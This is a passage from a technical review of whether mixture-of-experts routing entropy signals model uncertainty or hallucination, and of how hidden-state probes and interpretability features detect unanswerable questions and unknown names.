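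This supports part of the argument, but scrambled text, unlike the Mars question, is unusual in almost every respect. The mechanism also requires only that the router has not learned to respond to a kind of input, and the experts might still process that input well.

The router can also weight experts evenly when the model has all the knowledge it needs. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the router selects two experts that have both learned to add the same information about Paris. If their outputs are identical, the model gives the same answer with the same probability whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 (an entropy of 1 bit) or 0.9 and 0.1 (0.47 bits).

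Training doesn't favor either pair. When both experts produce the same output, Eⱼ(h) − y is zero for each, so the gradient on both scores vanishes. Exact duplicates are unlikely, but *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026), a statistical study of how well data can identify individual experts, describes a weaker form of the problem. When experts make similar predictions, changes in their weights can partly cancel out in the combined result, so the split between two experts is less meaningful the more interchangeable they are.

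### Entropy and free energy

Chen and colleagues recognise that several capable experts can share a token, and they use a second quantity to separate this case from ignorance. They treat routing entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, because it reflects competition between experts. For epistemic uncertainty, they use a quantity borrowed from physics, the free energy:

F = −log Σ exp(zᵢ), where i runs over all N experts

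This version omits a temperature setting. F is low when at least some scores are high, which Chen and colleagues interpret as strong evidence that the available experts suit the token. It is high when all scores are low. Combined with entropy, it gives four cases, shown here for a router with four experts:

| Scores | Normalised entropy | Free energy | Interpretation by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
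| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 0.19 | −6.05 | A specialised expert clearly fits |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1.00 | −7.39 | Several experts fit equally well |
| −2, −6, −6, −6 | 0.19 | 1.95 | The router favours an expert without good evidence |
| −6, −6, −6, −6 | 1.00 | 4.61 | No expert fits and none stands out |

The third row shows why low entropy does not guarantee a good match. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 8 from every score in the first row leaves the weights unchanged. Entropy can therefore be low even when all the scores are low, as long as they are still far apart. Chen and colleagues describe this case as one in which all scores are small in magnitude, which isn't quite right, because scores near zero are also near one another and give almost even weights.

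The same property of the softmax makes free energy hard to interpret. Adding a constant to every score changes F but not the weights, the layer's output or the balancing loss, so neither the prediction loss nor the balancing loss sets the overall level of the scores. A low level therefore need not mean weak evidence. Some models add a penalty that limits the size of the scores, but they do this to keep training stable. F also depends on the differences between scores, which entropy already reflects. Free energy seems better suited to sigmoid routers, where the level of a score affects the expert's weight.

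Interpreting routing entropy as aleatoric uncertainty is also problematic. More training should not remove aleatoric uncertainty, but Chen and colleagues found that average routing entropy fell during training as the experts became more distinct. Much of the entropy evidently came from the model's state, not the text. Their last case also combines high entropy with missing knowledge, so even within their own scheme, entropy alone cannot identify the kind of uncertainty.

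The experiments tested whether the two quantities improve training, not whether they measure what the names suggest. In one comparison, a small model ran extra experts for uncertain tokens. Its perplexity fell from 23.93 to 23.79 when free energy measured uncertainty and to 23.82 when entropy did, but the free-energy version also ran slightly more experts on average. When the measures were used to choose which tokens the balancing loss should affect, entropy did slightly better, with a perplexity of 23.75 against 23.77. None of the experiments tested either measure on questions the model could not answer.

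### The limit set by the hidden state

A router computes its routing weights from a token's hidden state alone, so they cannot contain any information about the input that the hidden state lacks. They usually contain much less. A hidden state in a large model typically has thousands of entries. OLMoE's router reduces these to 64 scores, and routing entropy reduces the scores to a single number.

Wang and colleagues observed this loss in five models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar router scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes did too. If the hidden states of answerable and unanswerable questions differ only in directions the router ignores, their routing entropies will be the same.

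Load balancing may make the router less sensitive to some of these directions. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that, in a simplified setting, a router can balance its experts only if it does not respond to the component that all the hidden states share. Otherwise, that component would push every token towards the same experts. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states within a text became more alike, and the router responded less to their shared component. Two models trained without a balancing loss did not show this pattern. If unanswerability shifted all of a question's hidden states in the same direction, a router like gpt-oss-20b's might filter out some of that shift.

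Nahshan and colleagues have evidence that hidden states contain information about errors, but that a router has to be trained to use it. They added a small component that reads the same hidden states as the router and trained it to predict the loss on the next token. On test questions, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the actual loss. They calculated this after averaging the results for each next token and layer, which removes much of the noise, so the correlation for individual tokens is probably lower. They did not report how well the original router's weights correlate with the loss.

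The limit applies to one token at one layer. Router weights from all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B could contain information that the hidden state at one layer lacks, so a routing detector could beat a probe that reads only that layer. The limit also concerns the best possible detector. A probe trained on a few hundred examples may miss a pattern in the hidden state that an entropy formula happens to capture.

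Routing entropy takes only a short calculation, because the model already computes the router scores, and a detector stores far fewer numbers than it would with a full set of hidden states. The formula itself requires no training or labelled questions. But the model's training does not determine whether high or low entropy accompanies errors, so a developer still needs some labelled examples to choose the direction and the threshold.

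## Testing routing signals on errors and unfamiliar inputs

Only experiments can show whether high routing entropy accompanies errors or unfamiliar inputs. Two studies of driving images reached different conclusions. In two studies of language models, routing entropy was a weak signal on its own, and in one of the models the relationship was the reverse of what the argument about ignorance predicts.

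### Images of unfamiliar roads

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or tree. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, combined two complete segmentation networks, one trained on urban scenes and the other on highway scenes from A2D2, a dataset of driving images. They kept both networks fixed and trained a router, which they call a gate, to weight their predictions. Both networks process every image, so the design is much simpler than an MoE layer in a language model.

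The test compared 2,842 new urban and highway images with 1,421 "ambiguous" images, whose scenes did not appear in the training data. Gate entropy was almost the same for both sets. This counts against gate entropy as a signal of unfamiliar inputs, because scenes that are hard to classify as urban or highway should be the most likely to split the gate's weight evenly. The evidence comes from calibration measures, which compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. Pavlitska and colleagues did not compute an AUROC for telling the two sets apart, so a small difference may still exist.

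They had more success with measures based on the experts' predictions. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the combined prediction for a pixel. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the experts' individual predictions, so it measures only their disagreement. Suppose one expert is certain that a pixel is road and the other is certain it is pavement. With equal weights, the combined prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each expert's prediction has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If both experts gave road and pavement 50 percent each, the predictive entropy would still be 1 bit, but the mutual information would be zero.

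On the ambiguous scenes, predictive entropy was the best calibrated of these measures. It beat an ensemble, which averages the same two networks, on all but one calibration metric. Mutual information was less reliable. A third measure, the variance of the experts' predictions around their combined prediction, did consistently worse.

The ranking changed when Pavlitska and colleagues corrupted the familiar images with noise, blur and 17 other kinds of damage. Their score, averaged over thresholds, rewarded models for being certain about the patches of an image they got right and uncertain about those they got wrong. With mutual information, the mixture of experts scored 93 percent and the ensemble 78. With predictive entropy, both scored about 79, while a single network run with some of its units randomly switched off scored 88. So even for one model, the best measure depends on the metric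 and on whether the images are unfamiliar or damaged.

Disagreement between experts also seems to be a useful sign of uncertainty only when the experts differ. In a second experiment, Pavlitska and colleagues trained up to ten experts on the same street scenes from another dataset, Cityscapes, and the experts did not specialise. Ensembles were slightly more accurate than the mixtures and better calibrated overall.

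In *Unseen data detection using routing entropy in mixture-of-experts for autonomous vehicles*, Lee, Shin and Park (2025) report a better result for routing entropy, also with a segmentation model for driving. They expected the router to concentrate its weight on fewer experts when an input was familiar than when it was unfamiliar. They found that the entropy of the routing scores effectively detected unfamiliar inputs, and that adding it to an existing method based on the model's output significantly improved detection.

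The routers may explain the difference between the two studies. The gate in the A2D2 experiment had only two options, and its training could not influence the experts, so its weights may carry less information than those of a router trained together with its experts.

For a developer, the more useful finding is that routing entropy improves detection when combined with an output-based method. A combination does better than its parts only if they miss different inputs. An output-based method will miss an unfamiliar image if the network is confidently wrong about it. Routing entropy could catch some of those images if the router spreads its weight across experts when processing them, so it could help even if it is a weak detector by itself.

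### A router that outputs a variance

Li tested routing entropy on text, using IBM's Granite 3.1 model with 3 billion parameters and 40 experts per layer, of which 8 run for each token. Li first trained the model on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science, then tested whether routing entropy could distinguish these questions from those in four other sets. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions and differ only slightly from OpenBookQA, while MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and the professional law section of MMLU differ much more.

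Li also replaced some of the standard routers with Bayesian ones, which treat each expert's score as uncertain. The table shows AUROCs for the standard model and for the best-performing Bayesian version.

| Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard router: routing entropy | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.683 | 0.679 |
| Standard router: output entropy | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.783 | 0.762 |
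| Bayesian router: routing entropy | 0.615 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.692 |
| Bayesian router: score variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.834 | 0.844 |
| Bayesian router: output entropy | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.843 | 0.853 |

With the standard router, routing entropy did no better than output entropy on ARC-Easy and clearly worse on the other three sets. Making the router Bayesian hardly changed how well its entropy worked as a signal. The gain came from the variance of the router's scores, which a standard router does not have.

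To produce this variance, Li added a small network that reads the same hidden state as the router. In the simpler version, it outputs two numbers for each expert: a correction Δ to the router's score z, and a standard deviation σ. The score then becomes a random draw,

z′ = z + Δ + σε

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The version in the table also learns how the scores of different experts vary together. The uncertainty signal is the sum of the variances over all experts, which the network computes directly, without any sampling.

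During training, the router makes one draw per token and sends the token to the experts with the highest drawn scores. The loss has two parts, the error on the question and β times a penalty:

½ Σ (Δᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1), where i runs over all experts

The penalty is smallest when every correction is 0 and every variance is 1. It keeps the network from removing the noise altogether, which would often be the easiest way to answer the training questions correctly.

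A simplified calculation shows how the two parts balance. Suppose that noise with variance v in one expert's score raises the error by cv/2, where c measures how much the choice of experts matters for that token. The total cost is smallest at

v = β / (β + c)

If the choice does not matter (c = 0), the variance stays at 1. If c is three times β, the variance falls to 0.25. If all 40 experts were in the same situation, the signal would be 40 in the first case and 10 in the second. Training therefore lowers the variance on familiar inputs wherever random routing would cause errors.

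The training data contains no medical or legal questions, so nothing in training lowers the variance on them. If the variance stays closer to 1 on those questions, it will be higher than on OpenBookQA. This plausibly explains why the signal works but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the network's output for unfamiliar hidden states is an extrapolation. Li's related explanation is that uncertainty about the scores before the softmax is more informative than the entropy of the weights after it. Entropy depends only on the gaps between the scores, while the variance describes how far each score could move.

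Such training failed with one of the other routers, which learned a temperature for each token, a single number that sets how randomly it picks the experts. Li expected the temperature to rise on unfamiliar questions, but its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all four sets. Li attributes this to the error on the training questions, which dominated the penalty and pushed the temperature down for every input.

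The thesis concludes that the Bayesian router signals decisively outperform output entropy, but the table supports this only against the standard model's output entropy. Within the Bayesian model, output entropy was slightly better than the variance on all four sets, so anyone who has trained such a router could use output entropy instead.

The improvement in output entropy is probably related to overconfidence. On OpenBookQA, the standard model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, and the Bayesian router reduced this to 1.5. The Bayesian router also made routing steadier. When Li added a little noise to the input of the modified layers, the overlap between the old and new sets of experts was equivalent to keeping about 6.3 of the 8 experts with the standard router and 7.6 with the Bayesian one. The method added only about 1 percent more computation,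 but it requires training on the task.

A detector could pass this test by recognising a question's subject. Medical and legal questions differ from elementary science questions in vocabulary, and legal questions are usually much longer. A classifier given only the words would probably separate them almost perfectly, so 0.84 is not a high score.

The model may also answer unfamiliar questions correctly. When Li tuned the standard model separately on each set, its accuracy was 75 percent on OpenBookQA, 88 percent on ARC-Challenge and 55 percent on medicine, so ARC-Challenge seems easier for this model than OpenBookQA, the set that counted as familiar. The thesis does not report how accurately the OpenBookQA model answered the four other sets, so the variance may track unfamiliar subjects but not mistakes. The thesis covers one language model and only multiple-choice questions, all of which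 have a correct option.

### Hallucinated answers about the news

Fonseca and colleagues tested routing signals on errors in generated text. Their detector, InnerExpert, uses many internal signals for each token of an answer to estimate the chance that the token belongs to a hallucination. They justify using routing signals partly by citing the driving study by Pavlitska and colleagues, which gives some support to measures of disagreement between experts but none to routing entropy.

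The training questions came from RealTime QA, a platform that regularly publishes questions about current events. OLMoE and Gemma 4 26B, a Google model that runs 8 of 128 experts plus a shared one in each of 30 layers, both answered 2,318 questions from 2024 and 2025. They answered each question once with a passage of evidence in the prompt and once without, producing 4,636 answers per model, each limited to 65 tokens.

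Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with the evidence and labelled the answer as hallucinated or grounded. It also copied out the unsupported passages, which supplied the labels for individual tokens. One person then judged 200 of the answers without seeing the labels and agreed with GLM-5.1 on 86.5 percent of them. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, GLM-5.1 had labelled the answer as hallucinated and the person had judged it grounded.

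In one published example, Gemma was asked who won Director of the Year at a film festival, and the evidence mentioned only the director of "Barbie". Gemma correctly answered Greta Gerwig, but GLM-5.1 labelled this a hallucination, presumably because the passage does not contain her name. A "hallucinated" label can therefore mean that the evidence does not support the answer, even if the answer is true.

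For each token, the detector receives 1,360 numbers from OLMoE or 4,470 from Gemma. In OLMoE, 1,024 of these describe how much the answer has used each expert so far, and 16 are routing entropies, one per layer. The rest come from the hidden states, the attention weights, the expert outputs and two summaries of expert usage, the Gini impurity and the inverse Herfindahl index. The signals that Fonseca and colleagues list add up to 1,376 numbers, so one signal is missing from either the count or the classifier.

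They trained five kinds of classifier on these numbers and took the highest token score as the score for the whole answer. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did best on average. They tested the classifiers on 365 RealTime QA questions from the first half of 2026 and 200 questions each from SQuAD, NQ-Open, TruthfulQA and FreshQA. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting hallucinated answers across the five sets.

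| Score | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| "Expert entropy" | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Similarity of expert outputs | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Output entropy | 0.381 | 0.604 |
| Perplexity | 0.172 | 0.608 |
| Hidden-state score | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.770 | 0.584 |
| HaluNet | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| InnerExpert (XGBoost) | 0.882 | 0.912 |

The hidden-state score measures how much the answer's hidden states vary. HaluNet is a trained detector that uses output probabilities and hidden states but no routing signals. Fonseca and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description because no code was available.

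The paper does not define "expert entropy", the strongest single routing signal on Gemma. It is most likely the entropy of expert usage, since it appears beside the Gini impurity of expert usage, which had a similar AUROC (0.824) on that model.

The best classifiers did less well at identifying which tokens were wrong, with a token-level AUROC of 0.76 on OLMoE and 0.75 on Gemma. Routing entropy alone scored 0.57 and 0.45.

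### A signal that changes direction

The AUROC of 0.327 means Gemma's hallucinated answers tended to have lower routing entropy than its grounded ones. Reversing the score would give 0.673, which is more informative than the 0.565 on OLMoE, but a developer has to know to reverse it.

A detector that uses no labels has to assume that high entropy is a warning. That rule is slightly better than guessing on OLMoE, but on Gemma it would rank the grounded answer as more suspicious in about 67 percent of the pairs. The opposite rule would work on Gemma, but its AUROC on OLMoE would be 0.435, which is worse than guessing.

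A few labelled answers are enough to determine a signal's direction only if the signal is fairly strong. With 20 hallucinated and 20 grounded answers, the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.09, so a developer would choose the wrong direction about 3 percent of the time on Gemma and about a quarter of the time on OLMoE.

Even then, the direction may not hold for other questions. Fonseca and colleagues report only each routing signal's average over the five test sets, so the direction could differ between sets within one model. They also pooled each signal over tokens by its mean or maximum, whichever gave the better result. If "better" meant a higher AUROC, the other method put Gemma's routing entropy even further below 0.5.

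Signals from the output have the same problem. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.172 on OLMoE, so reversing the score would give 0.828, which is better than semantic entropy. OLMoE's hallucinated answers usually had lower perplexity, meaning higher confidence, than its other answers. Answer length may explain part of this, as in the earlier comparison between "Neil Armstrong" and a full sentence that names him.

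Something similar could explain the direction of the result on Gemma. In the published examples, its grounded answers are often just a name or a number, while its hallucinated ones tend to be full sentences. Bandarkar and colleagues noted that router weights depend on a token's type and part of speech. Average routing entropy could differ between the two groups because they contain different kinds of words, regardless of any uncertainty about the facts.

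### Evidence and length as shortcuts

Because the data include answers with and without evidence, the detector could score well by learning to tell these two groups apart, which is easier than detecting hallucinations. In the training data, 85.4 percent of Gemma's answers without evidence were hallucinated, compared with only 13.3 percent of those with evidence. For OLMoE, the shares were 99.7 and 66.2 percent.

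Consider a detector that knows only whether the prompt contained evidence and gives every answer without it the higher score. On Gemma's training labels, it would flag 1,980 of the 2,289 hallucinated answers (86.5 percent) and 338 of the 2,347 grounded ones (14.4 percent). Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

(1 + 0.865 − 0.144) / 2 = 0.86

The same calculation gives 0.80 for OLMoE. InnerExpert reached 0.912 and 0.882 on the test sets, so much of its performance could come from detecting whether the prompt included evidence. InnerExpert does not take the prompt's tokens as input, but the answer's hidden states depend on them. A real system needs no detector for this, because it can check whether it supplied a document.

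These calculations use the training labels, and the proportions in the test sets differ somewhat. The test sets also mix answers with and without evidence. An appendix lists 200 of each for each of the four additional datasets, although the main text states that three of them have only answers without evidence. For TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, the evidence was the reference answer itself, so the model only had to repeat it when the prompt contained it.

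Reply length could also distinguish answers given with evidence from those given without it. In the example about Covid-19 vaccination, Gemma replies "19%" with evidence and writes a paragraph of more than 40 words without it. Usage entropy tends to rise with the number of tokens, so it would probably differ between these replies for that reason alone. The 0.884 for "expert entropy" may therefore partly reflect reply length, and Fonseca and colleagues did not include token count among their baselines.

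Taking the maximum over tokens strengthens the effect of length. If each token of a correct answer independently has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, then 4 percent of two-token answers and 55 percent of 40-token answers will contain at least one. If longer answers are also more often hallucinated, the AUROC will rise even though the detector does no better than chance on individual tokens.

The simplest check would be to calculate the AUROC separately for answers with and without evidence, and then compare answers of similar length. This is possible for Gemma, because 338 of its 2,318 training answers without evidence were grounded, but not for OLMoE, which had only six such answers.

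The results for OLMoE are uncertain for the same reason. Hallucinated answers made up 77 to 95 percent of its test sets. TruthfulQA and NQ-Open each contained only 19 grounded answers, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change that set's AUROC by 0.05. InnerExpert outperformed HaluNet on OLMoE by an average of 0.03.

### What the router contributes

Fonseca and colleagues report how well each signal performs alone and how well all of them perform together, but they did not train InnerExpert without the routing signals, so it is unclear whether those signals add anything to the hidden states and attention weights. The closest test is the comparison with HaluNet, which InnerExpert beat by 0.01 on Gemma and 0.03 on OLMoE. The two detectors also use different classifiers and summarise the hidden states differently, so the routing signals may not explain even that advantage.

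The comparison between single and combined signals is also uneven, because InnerExpert was trained on thousands of labelled answers and can weight each layer separately. The single signals were averaged across layers without training, so layers with opposite patterns could cancel out. A fair test of whether the other signals add information would compare InnerExpert with a classifier trained only on OLMoE's 16 routing entropies, which could do much better than 0.565.

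Computing the additional signals also takes time. OLMoE needed 1.1 seconds to generate 100 tokens, and 3.5 seconds with InnerExpert running. For Gemma, the time rose from 3.8 to 9.4 seconds. HaluNet added little, taking 1.3 seconds with OLMoE and 4.1 with Gemma. Semantic entropy was the slowest of these methods, at 6.7 and 21.9 seconds. Most of InnerExpert's added time goes into collecting and summarising the internal signals, including the separate output of every selected expert. Routing entropy alone should take far less time, but Fonseca and colleagues timed all the routing signals together.

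On Gemma's answers to NQ-Open, the XGBoost version ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.865, but classified them poorly. Its F1 score was only 0.41 at the threshold chosen in training, while flagging every answer would have given 0.74. This is probably because Fonseca and colleagues chose the threshold using the same answers they had trained the final classifier on. A classifier tends to give more extreme scores to examples it was trained on, so a threshold that suits them can be too strict for new ones. A simpler neural network trained on the same signals had an average AUROC of 0.896 on Gemma, nearly the same as XGBoost's, but a much higher average F1 score (0.85 versus 0.55).

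### Questions that have no answer

None of these four studies tests routing entropy on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. They do not use SQuAD 2.0, SelfAware, KUQ or pairs of complete and incomplete maths problems. The InnerExpert experiment takes its SQuAD questions from the original 2016 dataset, in which the passage always contains the answer.

FreshQA comes closest to a test of unanswerable queries because it includes some questions with false premises. But Fonseca and colleagues report only one result for the whole set, and the label still describes whether the answer is grounded, not whether the question can be answered. A model that corrects a false premise has given a grounded answer, even though the question should not get a direct answer.

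One of InnerExpert's training examples shows that detecting hallucinations and detecting unanswerable questions can require different scores. The question asks for the name of a new restaurant in Rehoboth Beach, Delaware, and the evidence is empty. Gemma replied that it could not identify the restaurant, which GLM-5.1 labelled as grounded. OLMoE claimed that no new restaurant had opened, which GLM-5.1 labelled as hallucinated. InnerExpert learned to give the first reply a low score and the second a high one, which is right for a hallucination detector. A detector of unanswerable questions should give a high score in both cases, preferably before the model replies, because neither model could answer the question.

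The RealTime QA data could support a direct test with one change. Instead of removing the evidence, researchers could replace it with a passage of similar length on the same topic that does not contain the answer. Every prompt would then include a passage, so the presence of one would not distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Researchers could place the question after the passage and record the routing entropy of the question's tokens before the model generates anything. If the entropy changed in the same direction for most questions in both OLMoE and Gemma, that would be evidence that the router responds to missing information.

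## Reading answerability from hidden states

Researchers have tested whether hidden states can be used to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions since at least 2023, and a simple linear classifier can usually tell the two apart fairly well. It is harder to establish what the classifier detects, and whether the model's tendency to answer depends on the same information.

### Fitting the probe

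A developer starts with a few hundred to a few thousand labelled questions and splits them into training, validation and test sets. As Kamiński and colleagues did, the developer runs the model once on each prompt, without generating a reply, and saves the last token's hidden state at every layer. In a chat model, this token is usually the same for every question, so any differences in its hidden states must come from the text before it.

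Next, the developer standardises each entry of the hidden state by subtracting its training average and dividing by its training standard deviation. Without this step, a penalty on large weights would favour entries that happen to have large values. The developer then fits a logistic regression at each layer, uses the validation set to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty, and runs the chosen probe on the test set once.

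The separate test set matters because hidden states are large. Each hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so a linear classifier can almost always fit 2,000 training questions perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training questions is therefore no evidence that the hidden states encode answerability.

### Probe or difference of means

A simpler method is to subtract the average hidden state of the answerable questions from that of the unanswerable ones. The result is a direction, and a new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. The only other choice is a threshold for the score.

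Suppose each hidden state had only two entries. The first rises when the answer is missing but also depends on the subject of the passage. The second depends only on the subject.

| Question | Hidden state | Score along the difference of means | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, subject A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Answerable, subject B | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| Unanswerable, subject A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
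| Unanswerable, subject B | (6, 4) | 6 | 2 |

The averages are (2, 2) for the answerable questions and (4, 2) for the unanswerable ones. Their difference is (2, 0), so this method ignores the second entry. With a threshold of 3, halfway between the averages, it misclassifies two of the four questions. A logistic regression with a light penalty learns weights of nearly equal size and opposite sign, so its score is close to a multiple of the last column. These weights cancel the influence of the subject, and the regression classifies all four questions correctly.

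The correction works only while the second entry keeps the same relation to the first. If the second entry were 2 lower for every question in a new dataset, every value in the last column would rise by 2, and a threshold of 1 would flag all the questions. The difference of means would still give the same scores.

### Models that answer anyway

Slobodkin and colleagues used such probes to test whether a model's hidden states encode that a question is unanswerable even when the model invents an answer. They studied three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion parameters, using questions with supplied passages. For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression on final-layer hidden states from 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. They took these states at the first generated token, slightly later than in the procedure above.

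They compared the probes with the models' own replies, first to a plain prompt and then to one with a hint about what to reply if the question had no answer. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the three models, with "unanswerable" as the positive class. The last row follows from the proportion of unanswerable questions in each test set.

| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
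| Replies, plain prompt | 37–46 | 6–22 | 7–17 |
| Replies, prompt with hint | 85–92 | 84–86 | 54–75 |
| Probe, plain prompt | 83–90 | 86–87 | 76–78 |
| Flagging every question | 67 | 82 | 57 |

On Natural Questions, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 had an F1 of 5.7 with the plain prompt, which corresponds to declining about 3 percent of the unanswerable questions. The probe of its hidden states scored 86.1, which requires flagging at least 76 percent of those questions. The probe therefore caught many unanswerable questions that the model went on to answer.

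The probe did only slightly better than flagging every question on Natural Questions, because 69 percent of that test set is unanswerable. The hint also did about as well as the probe on two of the three datasets, although it reduced F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3 percent. The probe's advantage was largest on MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning. It beat the hint there by 3 to 21 points, depending on the model.

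The probe reads the final layer's hidden state, from which the model directly computes its next-token probabilities, so it may only be detecting that a refusal was the second or third most probable reply. Slobodkin and colleagues have evidence that it often was. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable replies instead of one, and found more refusals as they kept more candidates. With three candidates, the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2 had an F1 on SQuAD 2.0 of 50.1 when only the top reply counted and 65.4 when a refusal anywhere among the three counted.

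They also tested whether the model uses the answerability information in its hidden states. They computed the smallest change to Flan-UL2's hidden states that would prevent any linear classifier from predicting answerability, and applied it at the first generation step. The F1 of the top reply fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the change made the model worse at declining unanswerable questions. The share of answerable questions with an exactly correct answer also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0 percent, so the change also removed something that helps the model answer these questions.

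### Choosing a direction by its effect

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* again uses the difference of means, but selects the layer and token by experiment. It tests chat-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, prompted to reply "unanswerable" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. It computes a candidate direction at every layer for each of the fixed tokens between the question and the reply.

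To compare the candidates, the method adds each direction to the hidden state at the place it came from while the model processes validation questions. It then records the probability p of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The candidate's score is

ψ = average of log(p / (1 − p)) over the validation questions

A p of 0.1 contributes −2.2 and a p of 0.9 contributes 2.2. The direction with the highest ψ becomes the detector. The selected directions came from near the middle of both networks, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layers 26 and 27 of 48 in Gemma. Many layers remain after these before the model chooses a word, so the score is less likely to merely repeat the output probabilities.

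The direction's F1 score, averaged over both classes and four datasets, was 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma when the test questions came from the same dataset as the direction. Logistic regression scored higher, at 86.5 and 87.8, but lost much more accuracy on other datasets. Both methods did better than the models' own replies, even though the prompt included the option to abstain.

The direction did best on RepLiQA, a set of questions about specially written documents that are not on the web. It scored 96.4 there with Llama, compared with 77.1 on MuSiQue. A model cannot remember the answers from training, so it can't use memory to fill in what the passage leaves out. The questions also require less reasoning than MuSiQue's, which may matter just as much.

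At the strongest setting, adding the direction to the hidden state made the models abstain on 96.8 percent of the unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2 percent of the answerable ones. Subtracting the direction reduced abstention to 19.4 and 2.0 percent, respectively.

These results show that the direction can control abstention, but not that it makes the model judge the passage insufficient. A direction that only encoded "reply with 'unanswerable'" would have the same effect, and the selection method favours such a direction because it rewards whatever raises the probability of "un". The accuracy of the scores on unmodified hidden states is better evidence that the direction carries information about the question.

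A post on the forum LessWrong, *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. If so, a developer who selects a direction in the hidden states by its effect on abstention could miss a better signal of answerability.

### What the probe may be reading

When a question comes with a passage, the simplest explanation is that the model looks for the answer while processing the prompt, and the hidden state at the end reflects whether it found one. In the linear-directions experiments, the prompt includes an instruction to check first whether the passage answers the question, so a probe could be reading the result of that check. The instruction probably isn't the full explanation, because most of the earlier probes scored about the same with and without the hint.

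Among 25 answerable items from Natural Questions that the linear direction misjudged, nine had a passage that contained the answer but didn't present it as an answer. For example, one question was about the top five leadership positions in the House of Representatives, and its passage listed the holders of special office suites, such as the Speaker and the Majority Leader. The signal seems to depend partly on how explicitly the answer is presented, which is close to but not the same as answerability.

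Instruction tuning could also produce part of the signal by teaching models to recognise the style of familiar test questions. Slobodkin and colleagues suggest that training on datasets like SQuAD is one reason their models detected unanswerable questions better there than on other datasets.

### Known and unknown names

A question about a person or a song often comes without a passage, so the model must rely on its training. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

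They used sparse autoencoders to break down the hidden state at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. They repeated this for each of the four kinds of name and ranked each feature by its worst result, so a feature that worked only for cities would rank low.

The best "known" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model responded to LeBron James, the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The best "unknown" feature responded to Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The real and altered titles are so alike that the features probably depend on whether the model has learned about the name, not on what kind of name it is. The "unknown" feature also responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", an unfamiliar string of letters, though most readers would know whom it meant.

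To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly every time. The change was about twice as large as the hidden state, so it may have put the model in a state that no ordinary question would produce.

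They also changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is stronger evidence that the model normally uses the feature, because the change removes the feature instead of adding an unusually large amount of it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The same feature also seems to interfere with recall. Certain attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, copy facts about a person from the name to the end of the prompt. They attend less to unknown names than to known ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature on a known name, these heads attended less to that name. The hidden state at the end of the prompt would then contain fewer facts about the person, which could be part of what a probe at that position detects.

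Asking the model directly is a poor substitute for reading its features. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### A refusal that recognition switches off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller account of how recognition affects refusal in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a second network that approximates the model with about 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to trace which features influenced a reply, then changed those features in the original model to test whether they had that influence.

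One example of an unfamiliar name is Michael Batkin. If the prompt is an unfinished sentence about the sport he plays, the model continues it with "pickleball". If a user asks the same thing in a chat, the reply is an apology and a statement that the model can't find a record of him. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, and a second group that responds to unfamiliar names strengthens them. Features related to sport make the model more likely to name one, but the "can't answer" features have a stronger effect.

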